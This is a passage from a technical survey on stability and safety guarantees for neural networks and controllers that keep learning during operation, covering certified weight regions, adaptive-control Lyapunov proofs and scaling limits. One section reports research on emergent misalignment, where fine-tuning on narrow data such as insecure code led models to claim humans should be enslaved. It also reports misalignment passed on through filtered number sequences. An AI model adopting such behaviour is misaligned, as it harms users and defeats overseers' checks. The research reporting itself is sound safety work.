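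Developers who use intervals to bound the weights must keep the window short or reduce the effect of each update. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

### Enforcing a limit or predicting the reachable weights

Projection changes the update rule to keep the weights within the outer limit of finite-time stability. Abstract Gradient Training leaves the rule unchanged and computes the set of weights that training can reach, so the developer must still check that this set lies within the permitted region.

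If the reachable box stays inside the certified box for T updates, the specification holds for those updates without any projection. Suppose the weight in the table starts at the optimum and may move by 0.22 in either direction. The interval method certifies 17 updates, enough for a day of Tab's releases but not for the 134 that Composer could make in four weeks. The weight's true range would never leave the permitted range, so the 17-update limit arises entirely because the intervals overestimate how far the weight can move.

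The methods also require different information. Abstract Gradient Training starts from an actual dataset and bounds the effect of changing part of it. It can therefore show how far bad logs might already have moved a model, but it cannot bound the effect of next week's data unless the developer assumes that each example could be anything. Only gradient clipping would then limit how far the weights could move. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and gradients clipped at 0.1, a weight can move by at most 0.16 in 16 updates and 1.34 in 134.

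Abstract Gradient Training and projection also differ when a model's outputs affect its later training data. Abstract Gradient Training keeps the unaltered examples fixed, so its bound omits any effect that a false click has on a recommender's later data. Projection keeps the weights in the certified region however users respond, but their responses may still change the data on which the specification depends.

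### The cost of confinement

Any weights inside a certified box meet the old requirements, but the box may not contain a good model for the new conditions. Anisimov and colleagues say this, and add that the box may not even contain a policy that still reaches the goal on the old task. In the digit test with an ordinary box, for example, accuracy on the second task was only 20%.

Drift in the optimum makes confinement more harmful over time. While the optimum is inside the box, projection does not weaken the tracking bound for plain gradient descent, because clipping never moves the weights further from a point in the box. But an optimum that starts at the centre of a box of half-width 0.22 and moves by 0.01 per update along one weight's axis reaches the edge after 22 updates. After 134 updates, even the closest permitted weights are 1.12 away from the optimum.

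Each new requirement can shrink the overlap of the boxes further. To give the weights more room, the developer can keep examples from the old tasks and compute a new box around the latest weights. In the two-weight example, training could move to a = 1.22 and b = 0.82, where the output is still about 1, and a new box there would let a rise further. Repeating this could let the model move along the curve of good solutions, one certified box at a time. With up to 15,000 stored examples, this approach greatly improved accuracy in the hardest version of Split-MNIST. However, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues drew only 200 examples per old task for each new box, which for a single task would require the 10.7-point margin calculated earlier.

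Depth is a harder limit. If a network multiplies its input by ten weights in turn, all starting at 1, each can rise by only about 4% before the output could exceed 1.5, compared with 22% for two weights. This restriction comes from the network's real sensitivity to its weights, and loose interval bounds restrict them further. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to become almost frozen, because small ranges there grow through the later layers. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

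The experiments reflect this limit. Only small networks had all their weights free to change, while ResNet18, PilotNet and the language models changed only in their final layers or not at all. Large networks raise problems beyond loose intervals, such as how to specify the behaviour that matters.

A developer can work around these limits by letting only the last layer learn, which gives tighter certificates but makes the system less able to adapt. Updating only a few weights is not enough if they are spread through the network. The drone described earlier retunes one small matrix in each layer, so a box for those matrices would still have to pass through every later layer.

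## Guarantees for neural controllers that adapt while running

A stability guarantee must cover the state of the machine as well as the controller's weights, so keeping the weights inside a certified region is not enough. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) reports that a network trained offline and then frozen lost control in 64 of 100 simulated runs. Online adaptation reduced the tracking error, but it carries the risk shown in Eising and Dörfler's earlier example, where a machine and a learning rule that were each stable became unstable when combined. In adaptive control, a field that dates from the 1950s, the designer addresses this risk by writing down a Lyapunov function for the machine and the weights together, then choosing an update rule that keeps the function from increasing.

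### One Lyapunov function for machine and weight

Let x be the tracking error, the difference between where a machine is and where it should be. Suppose it changes at the rate

x′ = θ*φ + u

Here u is the control signal, φ is a signal the controller can measure, and θ* is an unknown number. For a drone in wind, φ could be the squared airspeed and θ* a drag coefficient. The controller has one weight, θ, which is its estimate of θ*, and it applies

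u = −kx − θφ

The first term pushes the error towards zero with strength k, and the second cancels the estimated force. The error then follows

x′ = −kx + (θ* − θ)φ

Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, sets out the standard Lyapunov function for such systems. In one dimension it is

V = x²/2 + (θ* − θ)²/(2η)

where η is the adaptation rate, the counterpart of the step size. V changes at the rate

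−kx² + (θ* − θ)(φx − θ′/η)

The designer doesn't know θ* − θ, but can make the bracket beside it zero by choosing the update rule

θ′ = ηφx

V then changes at the rate −kx², so it never rises, whatever θ* is.

Since x²/2 is part of V, the tracking error cannot exceed √(2V(0)) over any finite horizon. With θ* = 2, η = 1 and both x and θ starting at zero, this limit is 2. If k and φ are both 1, the error peaks at about 1.1. If φ stays bounded, the error also converges to zero, because V decreases whenever x is not zero but cannot fall below zero.

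The weight need not converge to the true drag coefficient. If the wind drops before the controller has learned it, φ falls to zero, the update stops, and the estimate stays wrong. The tracking error is still zero, so good tracking is not evidence that the weight is correct.

### Persistent excitation

With several weights, φ is a vector, and at any moment the machine's response depends on only one combination of the weights. For example, if the unknown force is θ₁ + θ₂ × speed and the speed stays at 2, the data determine θ₁ + 2θ₂ but neither weight separately.

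A condition called persistent excitation rules this out. It holds if there are a window length and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length, the integral of (φ·v)² is at least α for every unit vector v. At a constant speed of 2, the condition fails because the integral is zero for one direction v. If the drone spends half of each five-second window at speed 0 and half at speed 2, the smallest integral is 1.9, so the condition holds with α = 1.9.

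Patil proves that the excitation condition holds exactly when the prediction loss, summed over each window, is strongly convex with curvature at least α. Excitation therefore provides the curvature μ that the earlier tracking bound assumed. With enough excitation, the weights converge exponentially.

Excitation requires movement, but controllers usually exist to keep something steady. An insulin pump, for example, would have to vary its doses to learn more about the user. *Concurrent learning* reduces this conflict by storing past measurements and replaying them in each update. If the stored measurements cover every direction, V shrinks in every direction, even when the machine is at rest. One period of varied operation is then enough, as long as θ* stays constant. If θ* drifts, old measurements pull the weights towards an outdated value, and discarding them loses the excitation they supplied.

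### Three classical failures

The scalar proof assumes that the equation describes the machine exactly, that measurements are perfect and that the actuators can deliver any control input u. Early adaptive controllers failed when these conditions did not hold.

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive controller, the MH-96, raised the feedback gain until the control surfaces oscillated slightly, then lowered it, which kept the aircraft close to instability. After an electrical disturbance, Adams misread an instrument, which led to a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the MH-96 then drove a growing oscillation in pitch that prevented him from regaining control. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, and the controller failed to reduce the gain. The loads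 passed 15 g before the aircraft broke apart. The scalar proof would not have covered this case either, because a saturated actuator cannot deliver the control input u that the proof requires.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in papers of 1982 and 1985 that adaptive controllers with correct stability proofs could still fail. In their best-known simulation, the designer modeled the machine as settling on a timescale of one second, leaving out two modes about fifteen times faster. The model is stable at any positive feedback gain, but the full machine becomes unstable at a gain of about 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. A desired course containing that frequency was enough to cause failure, because the machine responded half a cycle late and the update pushed the gain the wrong way. A persistent disturbance in the measured output, even a constant one, also made the gain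 climb until the machine became unstable.

The scalar example shows how noise can do this. If the unknown force is proportional to the error, φ = x and the update rule becomes θ′ = ηx², which is never negative, so the gain can only rise. With perfect measurements, x fades and the gain levels off. But if noise keeps the measured error at a root mean square of 0.1 and η = 1, the gain rises by 0.01 per second and reaches the limit of 17 after about 28 minutes. Tracking can look excellent until then. A controller that reset its gain every 15 minutes would never get much beyond half the limit, so a finite-time guarantee could hold even though a permanent one does not.

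Brian Anderson described a third failure, *bursting*, in 1985. When a machine runs quietly, its data barely constrain some combinations of weights, so noise slowly shifts them. Eventually the weights reach values that make the machine unstable, and its output swings violently. The swings provide the excitation the controller needs to relearn the correct weights, so the machine settles and the drift starts again. The average error over a long run can be small despite these bursts, and regret is a poor measure of safety for the same reason.

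### Leakage and projection

Two additions keep the weights bounded without excitation. *Leakage* pulls every weight towards zero at a rate set by σ:

θ′ = η(φx − σθ)

Suppose a disturbance of size at most w also acts on the machine, and ση is at most k. Then V changes at a rate of at most

−σηV + w²/(2k) + σθ*²/2

and eventually falls to no more than

θ*²/(2η) + w²/(2kση)

This is close to input-to-state stability, except that the first term remains even without a disturbance. With k = η = φ = 1, θ* = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight settles at 1.82 instead of 2, and the tracking error settles at 0.18 instead of zero. The bound is loose, since it allows an error of 2.

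Reducing σ reduces the bias but can make the bound too loose to be useful. At σ = 0.000001 and w = 0.1, the certified limit on the tracking error is 100. Liu Hsu and Ramon Costa showed in 1987 that leakage can itself cause bursting. During quiet operation, leakage erases the weights that were stabilising the machine, and the machine becomes unstable until the controller relearns them.

*Projection* keeps the weights inside a chosen convex region, as in the certified boxes described earlier. Patil notes that if θ* lies inside the region, projection can never increase V, so it adds no bias. Projection also gives a fallback guarantee that doesn't depend on the update rule. In the example, confining θ to between −3 and 3 limits the mismatch to 5, so the tracking error eventually stays below about 5 + w. The region only has to contain θ*, so unlike a certified box, it may also contain weights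 that violate the specification.

### Updating every layer of a deep network

In a neural controller, a network's output replaces θφ. The output isn't proportional to the weights, so the proof approximates it. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each weight. The gap between the ideal output and the actual one is then

J(θ* − θ) + remainder

J replaces φ in the update rule, and the proof treats the remainder as a disturbance. The remainder grows with the square of the weight error, so these guarantees usually require either initial weights close enough to θ* or leakage strong enough to dominate the remainder. Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida has developed such rules for several kinds of deep network.

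*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) extends the approach to networks that learn from predicted trajectories. Its method, NODE-CL, stores short stretches of recorded motion, predicts each one from its starting point, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Earlier concurrent-learning methods had to estimate accelerations, and noise in the velocity measurements corrupts those estimates. Patil compared the methods on four simulated machines from DeepMind's Control Suite, using networks of 73 to 162 weights. The table shows the median error in predicting one second ahead with noisy measurements, relative to the normal variation of the state.

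| Machine | Before learning | Earlier concurrent learning | NODE-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.16 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Cart and pole | 2.08 | 1.98 | 0.30 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 1.52 | 2.02 | 1.28 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Patil tuned the earlier method on noise-free data, which may exaggerate the gap. No method learned to predict a simulated swimmer using a 356-weight network.

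The theorem bounds the weight error, with constants that grow exponentially with the prediction horizon. In a test of a related version, doubling the horizon from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds raised the error by a factor of about 3.7. The theorem also assumes that another controller already keeps the machine's state bounded, so it doesn't guarantee the control itself. Without excitation, its long-run bound on the weight error is more than twice the radius of the permitted region, which is about what projection alone guarantees.

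Patil chose the gains in the experiments for performance, so the experiments did not test the certified settings. He found that learning stayed stable with gains well below the theorem's thresholds. In another test, where he knew the ideal weights, the weight error fell to 27% of its starting value in the directions the data excited, while the total weight error stayed near 80%.

*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a transformer with no prior training. The update rule has the same form as before, with the Jacobian, leakage and projection, and adjusts every layer during operation. Random forces act on the machine, so the theorem gives a probability that the tracking error and weight error stay within a limit.

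Akbari and colleagues flew a four-rotor drone outdoors for 240 seconds along a figure-eight course 15 metres wide. The tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres, fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres after ten seconds, and had a root mean square of 0.2175 metres over the whole flight. This shows that a small transformer can adapt fast enough for flight, at about 20 commands a second. It is weaker evidence that the adaptation helped, because the transformer sent velocity commands to a conventional autopilot and they report no flight with the adaptation switched off.

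The drone flew well, but this does not validate the theorem, contrary to the paper's suggestion. The certificate is vacuous for the settings used, which were a leakage σ of 0.000001, an adaptation rate of 0.02 and a maximum weight-vector size of 10. Even with no random forces and a network capable of a perfect fit, those settings put the certified limit above 100 metres. At that limit the guaranteed probability is zero, and a 90% guarantee would need a limit of at least 316 metres. The theorem would also require the transformer's output to be almost exactly linear in its weights across that whole range.

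Two earlier papers address what the network learns. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to the weight updates to encourage exploration, and bounds the resulting errors in probability. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) requires a weaker condition on stored data instead of a persistently exciting Jacobian, which nobody can verify during operation in a nonlinear system. In simulations, its method approximated the machine's behaviour 40.5% to 73.6% better than a baseline, but the tracking error was similar, so a controller can track equally well with a much worse model of the machine.

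### Adapting only part of the network

If only the last layer adapts, the output is linear in the adapting weights, so the remainder disappears and the scalar proof carries over almost directly. Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, was an early flight test of this design. They first trained a network to learn features of the aerodynamic forces that all winds share, using 12 minutes of flight data recorded at six wind speeds up to 6.1 metres per second. In flight, the network stayed fixed and the controller updated only the coefficients that combine its features.

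The drone flew figure-eights in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the highest speed in training. Caltech reported tracking errors 2.5 to 4 times smaller than those of comparable adaptive controllers without neural networks. The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a level that depends on measurement noise, the network's approximation error and how fast the wind changes. The approximation error is the hardest of these to bound in advance, because a wind unlike any in training may produce forces that no combination of the frozen features can represent.

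Later designs let more of the network change. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) updates the output layer in real time while a parallel process retrains copies of the hidden layers, which then replace the originals. Each replacement changes the features, so the stability analysis has to allow for sudden switches. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) selects a single layer to adapt after a fault and proves that the tracking error ends up within a bound. The proof assumes that some setting of that layer can compensate for the fault, which a developer could check only for faults known beforehand.

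### Safe model-based reinforcement learning

In adaptive control, engineers prove once that the update rule is safe and then let it run. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, instead checks the policy as data come in. It models the unknown part of the machine with a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible values with each prediction. Starting from a policy known to be safe in a small region, the algorithm finds the largest region where a Lyapunov function falls at every step for every behaviour of the machine within those ranges. It then explores only inside that region. New data narrow the ranges, so the certified region can grow and the policy can improve.

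In a simulated test, the method improved a neural network policy for balancing a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. The guarantee covers the machine's state under each certified policy, but not updates made between checks. The method therefore fits a system like Cursor's, which releases discrete versions, better than a controller that learns continuously.

The choice of Lyapunov function limits the region that can be certified as safe. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a neural network as the function so that the certified region could more closely match the shape of the true safe region. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained the controller and the function together, and used a solver to search for states where the function did not decrease. The computation needed for such checks rises steeply with the number of state variables.

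### Online active learning

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, seek to prove stability for deep networks of any size. In their framework, a network continually predicts or reconstructs sensor readings and updates every layer by gradient descent on the squared error. They call this "active learning", a term that more often means choosing which examples to label. For a fixed target, small enough updates never increase the squared error.

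Shen and colleagues then explain why a small output error is not enough. The updates stop when the error reaches zero, and a multilayer network can reach zero error with many different weights. For example, the two-weight network described earlier, which turns an input x into abx, gives the same output for every pair of weights on the curve ab = 1. In a larger network, sets of weights that produce the same outputs on current data can produce different outputs on later data, so a low prediction error may not last when conditions change.

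One proposed remedy is persistent excitation, which requires sufficiently varied inputs in every window of time. The argument for it is sound for a single node that adapts slowly, because each window then shrinks the weight error by at least a fixed fraction. The condition is demanding, however, because each input reveals the weight error in only one direction, so a node with 1,000 incoming weights needs at least 1,000 independent input patterns in every window.

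For a whole network, varied inputs may not help identify the weights. The Jacobian of the two-weight network is (bx, ax), which lies along the same line for every input x. No sequence of inputs can distinguish a = b = 1 from nearby pairs on the curve ab = 1.

The second remedy is leakage, which Shen and colleagues call active damping. Their proof that it drives every weight to its ideal value contains two errors. First, leakage pulls the weights towards zero, but the equation for the weight error omits this pull. Suppose the two-weight network should output x, the average of x² is 1, the learning rate is 1 and the leakage is 0.1. Even if the network starts at a correct solution, both weights settle at about 0.95 and the output stays 10% too small.

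The other error is in the cancellation at the centre of the proof. In the scalar example, the machine's equation determines how fast the tracking error changes, and the weight error appears in that equation. A prediction error has no such equation, because it depends directly on the current weights. Shen and colleagues first write the prediction error's rate of change in terms of how fast the weights change, but the matrix in their proof contains the weight errors instead of the weights' rates of change. The terms cancel only because of this substitution.

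Their conditions for a unique solution are also strict, and still do not guarantee one. Every activation function must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and the node-level proof requires its slope to stay above a positive minimum. These requirements exclude ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and the common sigmoid and tanh functions, whose slopes approach zero. The sensitivity of the output to each layer must also never be zero or change sign. In the two-weight network, the sensitivity to a is bx, so the condition fails when the input x changes sign.

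If the inputs and both weights stay positive, the two-weight network meets all these conditions but still has a curve of solutions. The conditions make each layer's weights unique only while the other layers stay fixed.

Shen and colleagues also claim convergence to a target that moves over time, but their derivation sets the target's speed to zero. If the target drifted steadily, the weights would generally lag behind it, as in the tracking bound for gradient descent. The paper contains no experiments. Shen and colleagues plan to test whether natural sensor streams are persistently exciting, and to study how to set the leakage to balance retaining old knowledge with adapting to new data.

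## Where the bounds break for large networks and learned policies

The stability proofs so far assume small steps, growth factors near or below 1, a target worth approaching, and behaviour that changes little when the weights change little. Experiments on large networks contradict all four assumptions. A developer can still recover a useful guarantee over a short window for some of these failures, but others have no good fix yet.

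### Training at the edge of stability

The theorem for non-convex losses requires a step size η of at most 1/L, where L is the largest curvature the model will meet. With an exact gradient, each update then lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f‖²

At η = 2/L this guaranteed decrease is zero. On a quadratic loss, any larger step makes the weights overshoot further with every update.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature at the current weights. They used the whole training set for every update, so there was no sampling noise. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the step size, then hovered there. In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with η = 0.01. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate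 along the steepest direction, and after about 215 updates the loss spiked. The loss then kept falling, unevenly, for the rest of the run, so the network trained well at a step size that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

Curvature can rise during training, so measuring it beforehand is not enough. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the step size that the theorem allows fell from 0.16 to 0.00045. Training with steps that small is usually too slow to be practical. Even on the small network, with a different loss, training took 3,700 updates with a step size that stayed below the threshold and 1,000 with a larger one. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it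 would stabilise.

Why doesn't training diverge? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an explanation that uses one more term of the loss's Taylor expansion than the usual proofs do. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x along the steepest direction. The gradient there differs from the gradient at the centre of the swing in two ways. One difference changes sign with the swing and averages out. The other is

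½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness. It points towards higher sharpness on both sides of the swing, and because updates move against the gradient, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. The sharpness then drops below 2/η and the swings die down.

A *central flow* is an equation for the average path through these swings. It follows the downhill direction but removes any part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. Central flows accurately predicted the long-run path of training on several kinds of network. They are not certificates, because their derivation is informal and covers only training without sampling noise. They also describe only the average path, while a safety guarantee has to cover the spikes too. The swings are often chaotic when the loss is steep in several directions at once.

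A more practical response is to keep the step size small. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 language model training runs in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training at various step sizes. They considered a model to be at the edge of stability if a step size slightly larger than the real one made the simulation diverge. Most runs spent long periods at the edge but left it once the step size was small enough. After a moderate cut in step size, the model could return to the edge, but after a large cut it stayed away for the rest of the run.

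This is encouraging for models that learn after release, since developers often fine-tune with much smaller steps than they use in pretraining. But Cai and colleagues studied only pretraining. They also found that large batches make training more likely to reach the edge. In one set of runs, this behavior was common at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 and largely absent at 256. Composer needs large batches, so its developers cannot assume that small steps alone keep it below the threshold.

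### Growth factors that compound

Where the loss curves downward, reducing the step size does not stop deviations from growing. In a direction with curvature −c, each gradient descent update multiplies a deviation by 1 + ηc, which is above 1 for every step size η. Cai and colleagues found downward curvature throughout pretraining.

After the first phase of training, the strongest downward curvature was at most a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. For plain gradient descent with η = 1/L, that ratio gives a growth factor of up to 1.1. The models used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, so 1.1 is only a guide. A developer who knows only L must allow for downward curvature as strong as L, which raises the factor to 2.

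| Growth per update | After 16 updates | After 100 updates | After 134 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 3.79 |
| 1.1 | 4.59 | About 13,800 | About 352,000 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |

With a factor of 1.1 per update, a deviation of 0.001 could reach 13.8 after 100 updates. Measuring more precisely helps little, because a deviation that starts ten times smaller could reach the same size after only 24 more updates. A smaller step doesn't help either if the model still has to learn as much. Cutting the step tenfold lowers the factor from 1.1 to 1.01, but the model then needs about 1,000 updates to learn the same amount, and over those updates the deviation could reach about 21.

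These bounds are correct but vacuous for a window of 100 updates. They assume that the deviation points in the worst direction at every update and that the curvature there never changes. In the simulations by Cai and colleagues, the quadratic approximation diverged while the real model trained normally. In the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues note that existing bounds on the gap between gradient descent and its continuous-time version grow exponentially, at a rate set by the most negative curvature, and are also far too pessimistic in practice.

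A developer can avoid the exponential growth factor by bounding how far the model moves from the version that passed its tests, rather than how far two training runs can separate or how far one run can stray from an optimum. This bound requires no knowledge of curvature. As shown earlier, gradient clipping is enough to guarantee a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of updates.

This limit holds for any loss and any data, but it does not guarantee that the model is near a good solution. It is useful only if small movements cause small changes in behaviour.

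### Many targets instead of one

The tracking bound limits the distance to θ*, but a large network has no single θ*. The rescaling described earlier leaves every output unchanged, and so does swapping two units in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The units in a layer of 64 can be arranged in about 10<sup>89</sup> ways. A model can therefore be far from a given optimum and still work perfectly. In the earlier two-weight policy, for example, the ideal solutions a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 are about 9 units apart.

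One way to repair the bound is to measure the distance to the nearest minimiser. Where the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds with constant μ, a model with excess loss G is within √(2G/μ) of some minimiser. With μ = 1, the earlier bound of 0.005 on the excess loss means the model is within 0.1 of one.

But some optima are more fragile than others. Raising b by 0.1 increases the policy's output by 10% at a = b = 1 but doubles it at a = 10, b = 0.1. A bound on the distance to the set of optima therefore also needs a limit on sharpness. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot settle where the curvature is above 20, the edge of stability for that step size. This rules out the fragile point, where the curvature is about 100.

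Another repair is to bound the change in outputs directly, by comparing the updated model with the tested one on a fixed set of inputs. Harmless rearrangements of the weights then don't count as changes. But the fixed set can miss rare inputs. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. An update can therefore leave behaviour intact on every input the developer tested and change it on others, and this happens in language models.

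### Narrow training, broad changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

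Emergent misalignment can affect a large share of a model's answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each fine-tuned on data from one field to induce it. On prompts outside that field, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5%, and the sports model 27.3%.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. A bound on movement calculated from step size, clipping and number of updates would be the same for a misaligned model and its control, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

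To turn a limit on how far the weights move into a limit on behaviour, a developer needs a constant that bounds how much behaviour can change per unit of distance, even on the worst data. Suppose some fine-tuning run moves the weights by 1 and raises the rate of misaligned answers by 30 percentage points. If the specification allows a rise of 0.1 points, a proportional bound permits a movement of at most 1/300, and the model could hardly learn anything within that distance.

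Restricting which weights can change is not enough either. An adapter freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer. A low rank limits the directions in which the layer can change, but not the size of the change. At rank 1, the lowest possible, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single rank-1 adapter produced emergent misalignment.

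Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's answers more harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports this for three models fine-tuned for one epoch on Dolly, an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers. Their answers to harmful requests then scored 0.30 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.20 (Qwen2.5-14B) and 0.22 (Qwen2.5-32B) on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, well above their scores before fine-tuning. Pruning certain weights before fine-tuning reduced the scores to between 0.04 and 0.15.

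The disturbance is hard to measure by inspecting the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can remove openly harmful examples but tend to miss the benign ones that erode safety training. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining data could still make it misaligned.

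*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Where early stopping was impossible, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. By contrast, all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned on all three datasets, even the model pretrained with extra examples of well-behaved AI.

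Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues warn that published rates of bad answers depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a specification should set separate limits for different kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice.

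The early-stopping result is the best available reply, and it supports short horizons, but it describes only what happens in typical runs. The safe number of updates has to be found by testing behaviour as the system updates, because no known property of the weights predicts it.

### Small changes over long episodes

Even a tight bound on each decision can fail for a policy that acts many times before anyone judges the outcome. Suppose that, in every situation, an update changes the policy's action probabilities by at most ε in total variation. It is then possible to simulate the old and new policies side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they agree, they also face the same situations. Over H actions, the chance that they ever disagree is at most

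Hε

The probability of any outcome of the episode can change by at most εH. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this bound is 1, so it doesn't exclude any change.

Multiplying the chances that the two policies agree at each action gives a slightly sharper limit, 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>H</sup>, or 63% in this case. Some policies reach this limit. For example, if the old policy never deletes a user's files and the new one does so with probability 0.001 at each action, 63% of episodes with 1,000 actions will include a deletion. The additive bound guarantees a total change below 1% over 134 updates only if each update changes the probabilities at each action by less than one part in ten million.

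Most changes are less harmful than this worst case. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions 50% of the time, and the new policy chooses one of them 50.1% of the time. That is also a change of 0.001 in total variation, but the KL divergence per action is only 0.000002. KL divergences add up over an episode, here to 0.002, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to the square root of half that sum. The probability of any outcome of the episode therefore changes by at most 3.2 percentage points. This improvement disappears when the new policy starts to take actions that the old one almost never took, which are often the actions that matter for safety.

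A developer can also reduce the number of actions that count toward the bound. Suppose software blocks all serious harm except at five points in an episode, and the tested policy causes harm at such a point with probability at most 0.0001 in any situation. After an update with ε = 0.001, the chance of harm over the whole episode is at most 5 × 0.0011, or 0.55%. This limit holds however long the episode is, but most of the protection comes from the software rather than the policy.

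### How large a system anyone has certified

For a controller with a neural Lyapunov function, the computationally demanding step is checking that the function decreases at every state in a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain one leading method in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the decrease over a box of states. If the bound is too weak, the verifier splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. They note that older methods, which pass the conditions to general-purpose logic or optimisation solvers, typically scale poorly.

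*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lyapunov function made of ReLU units. The function is linear within each of many regions, so the check in each region involves only the system's own equations. Hyperlyve took 77 seconds to certify a model of an epidemic spreading among ten sites, which has ten state variables. The competing tool Fossil ran out of time at eight variables.

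*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers machines under persistent disturbances, a setting closer to input-to-state stability. Its largest example is a robot arm with eight state variables. For systems with random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives firm guarantees for up to five variables. It reaches ten with a method based on sampled scenarios, but those guarantees hold with very high confidence rather than certainty.

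Larger systems can be certified as stable if they split into weakly connected parts. In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) certified a network of ten oscillators with two variables each. They found a Lyapunov function for each oscillator separately, then checked that the connections were too weak to destabilize them. This check is similar to the small-gain condition for feedback loops.

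| Work | System | State variables | Networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic among ten sites | 10 | Lyapunov function with three layers of 8 units | 77 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-link arm with a neural controller | 4 | Controller with four layers of 64 units, Lyapunov function with three layers of 14 | 53 minutes |
| *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* | Robot arm under disturbances | 8 | Lyapunov function with two layers | About 9.5 hours for the hardest condition |
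| Liu and colleagues | Ten coupled oscillators | 20, in pairs | One small Lyapunov function per oscillator | 5 to 13 hours for the sparser network |

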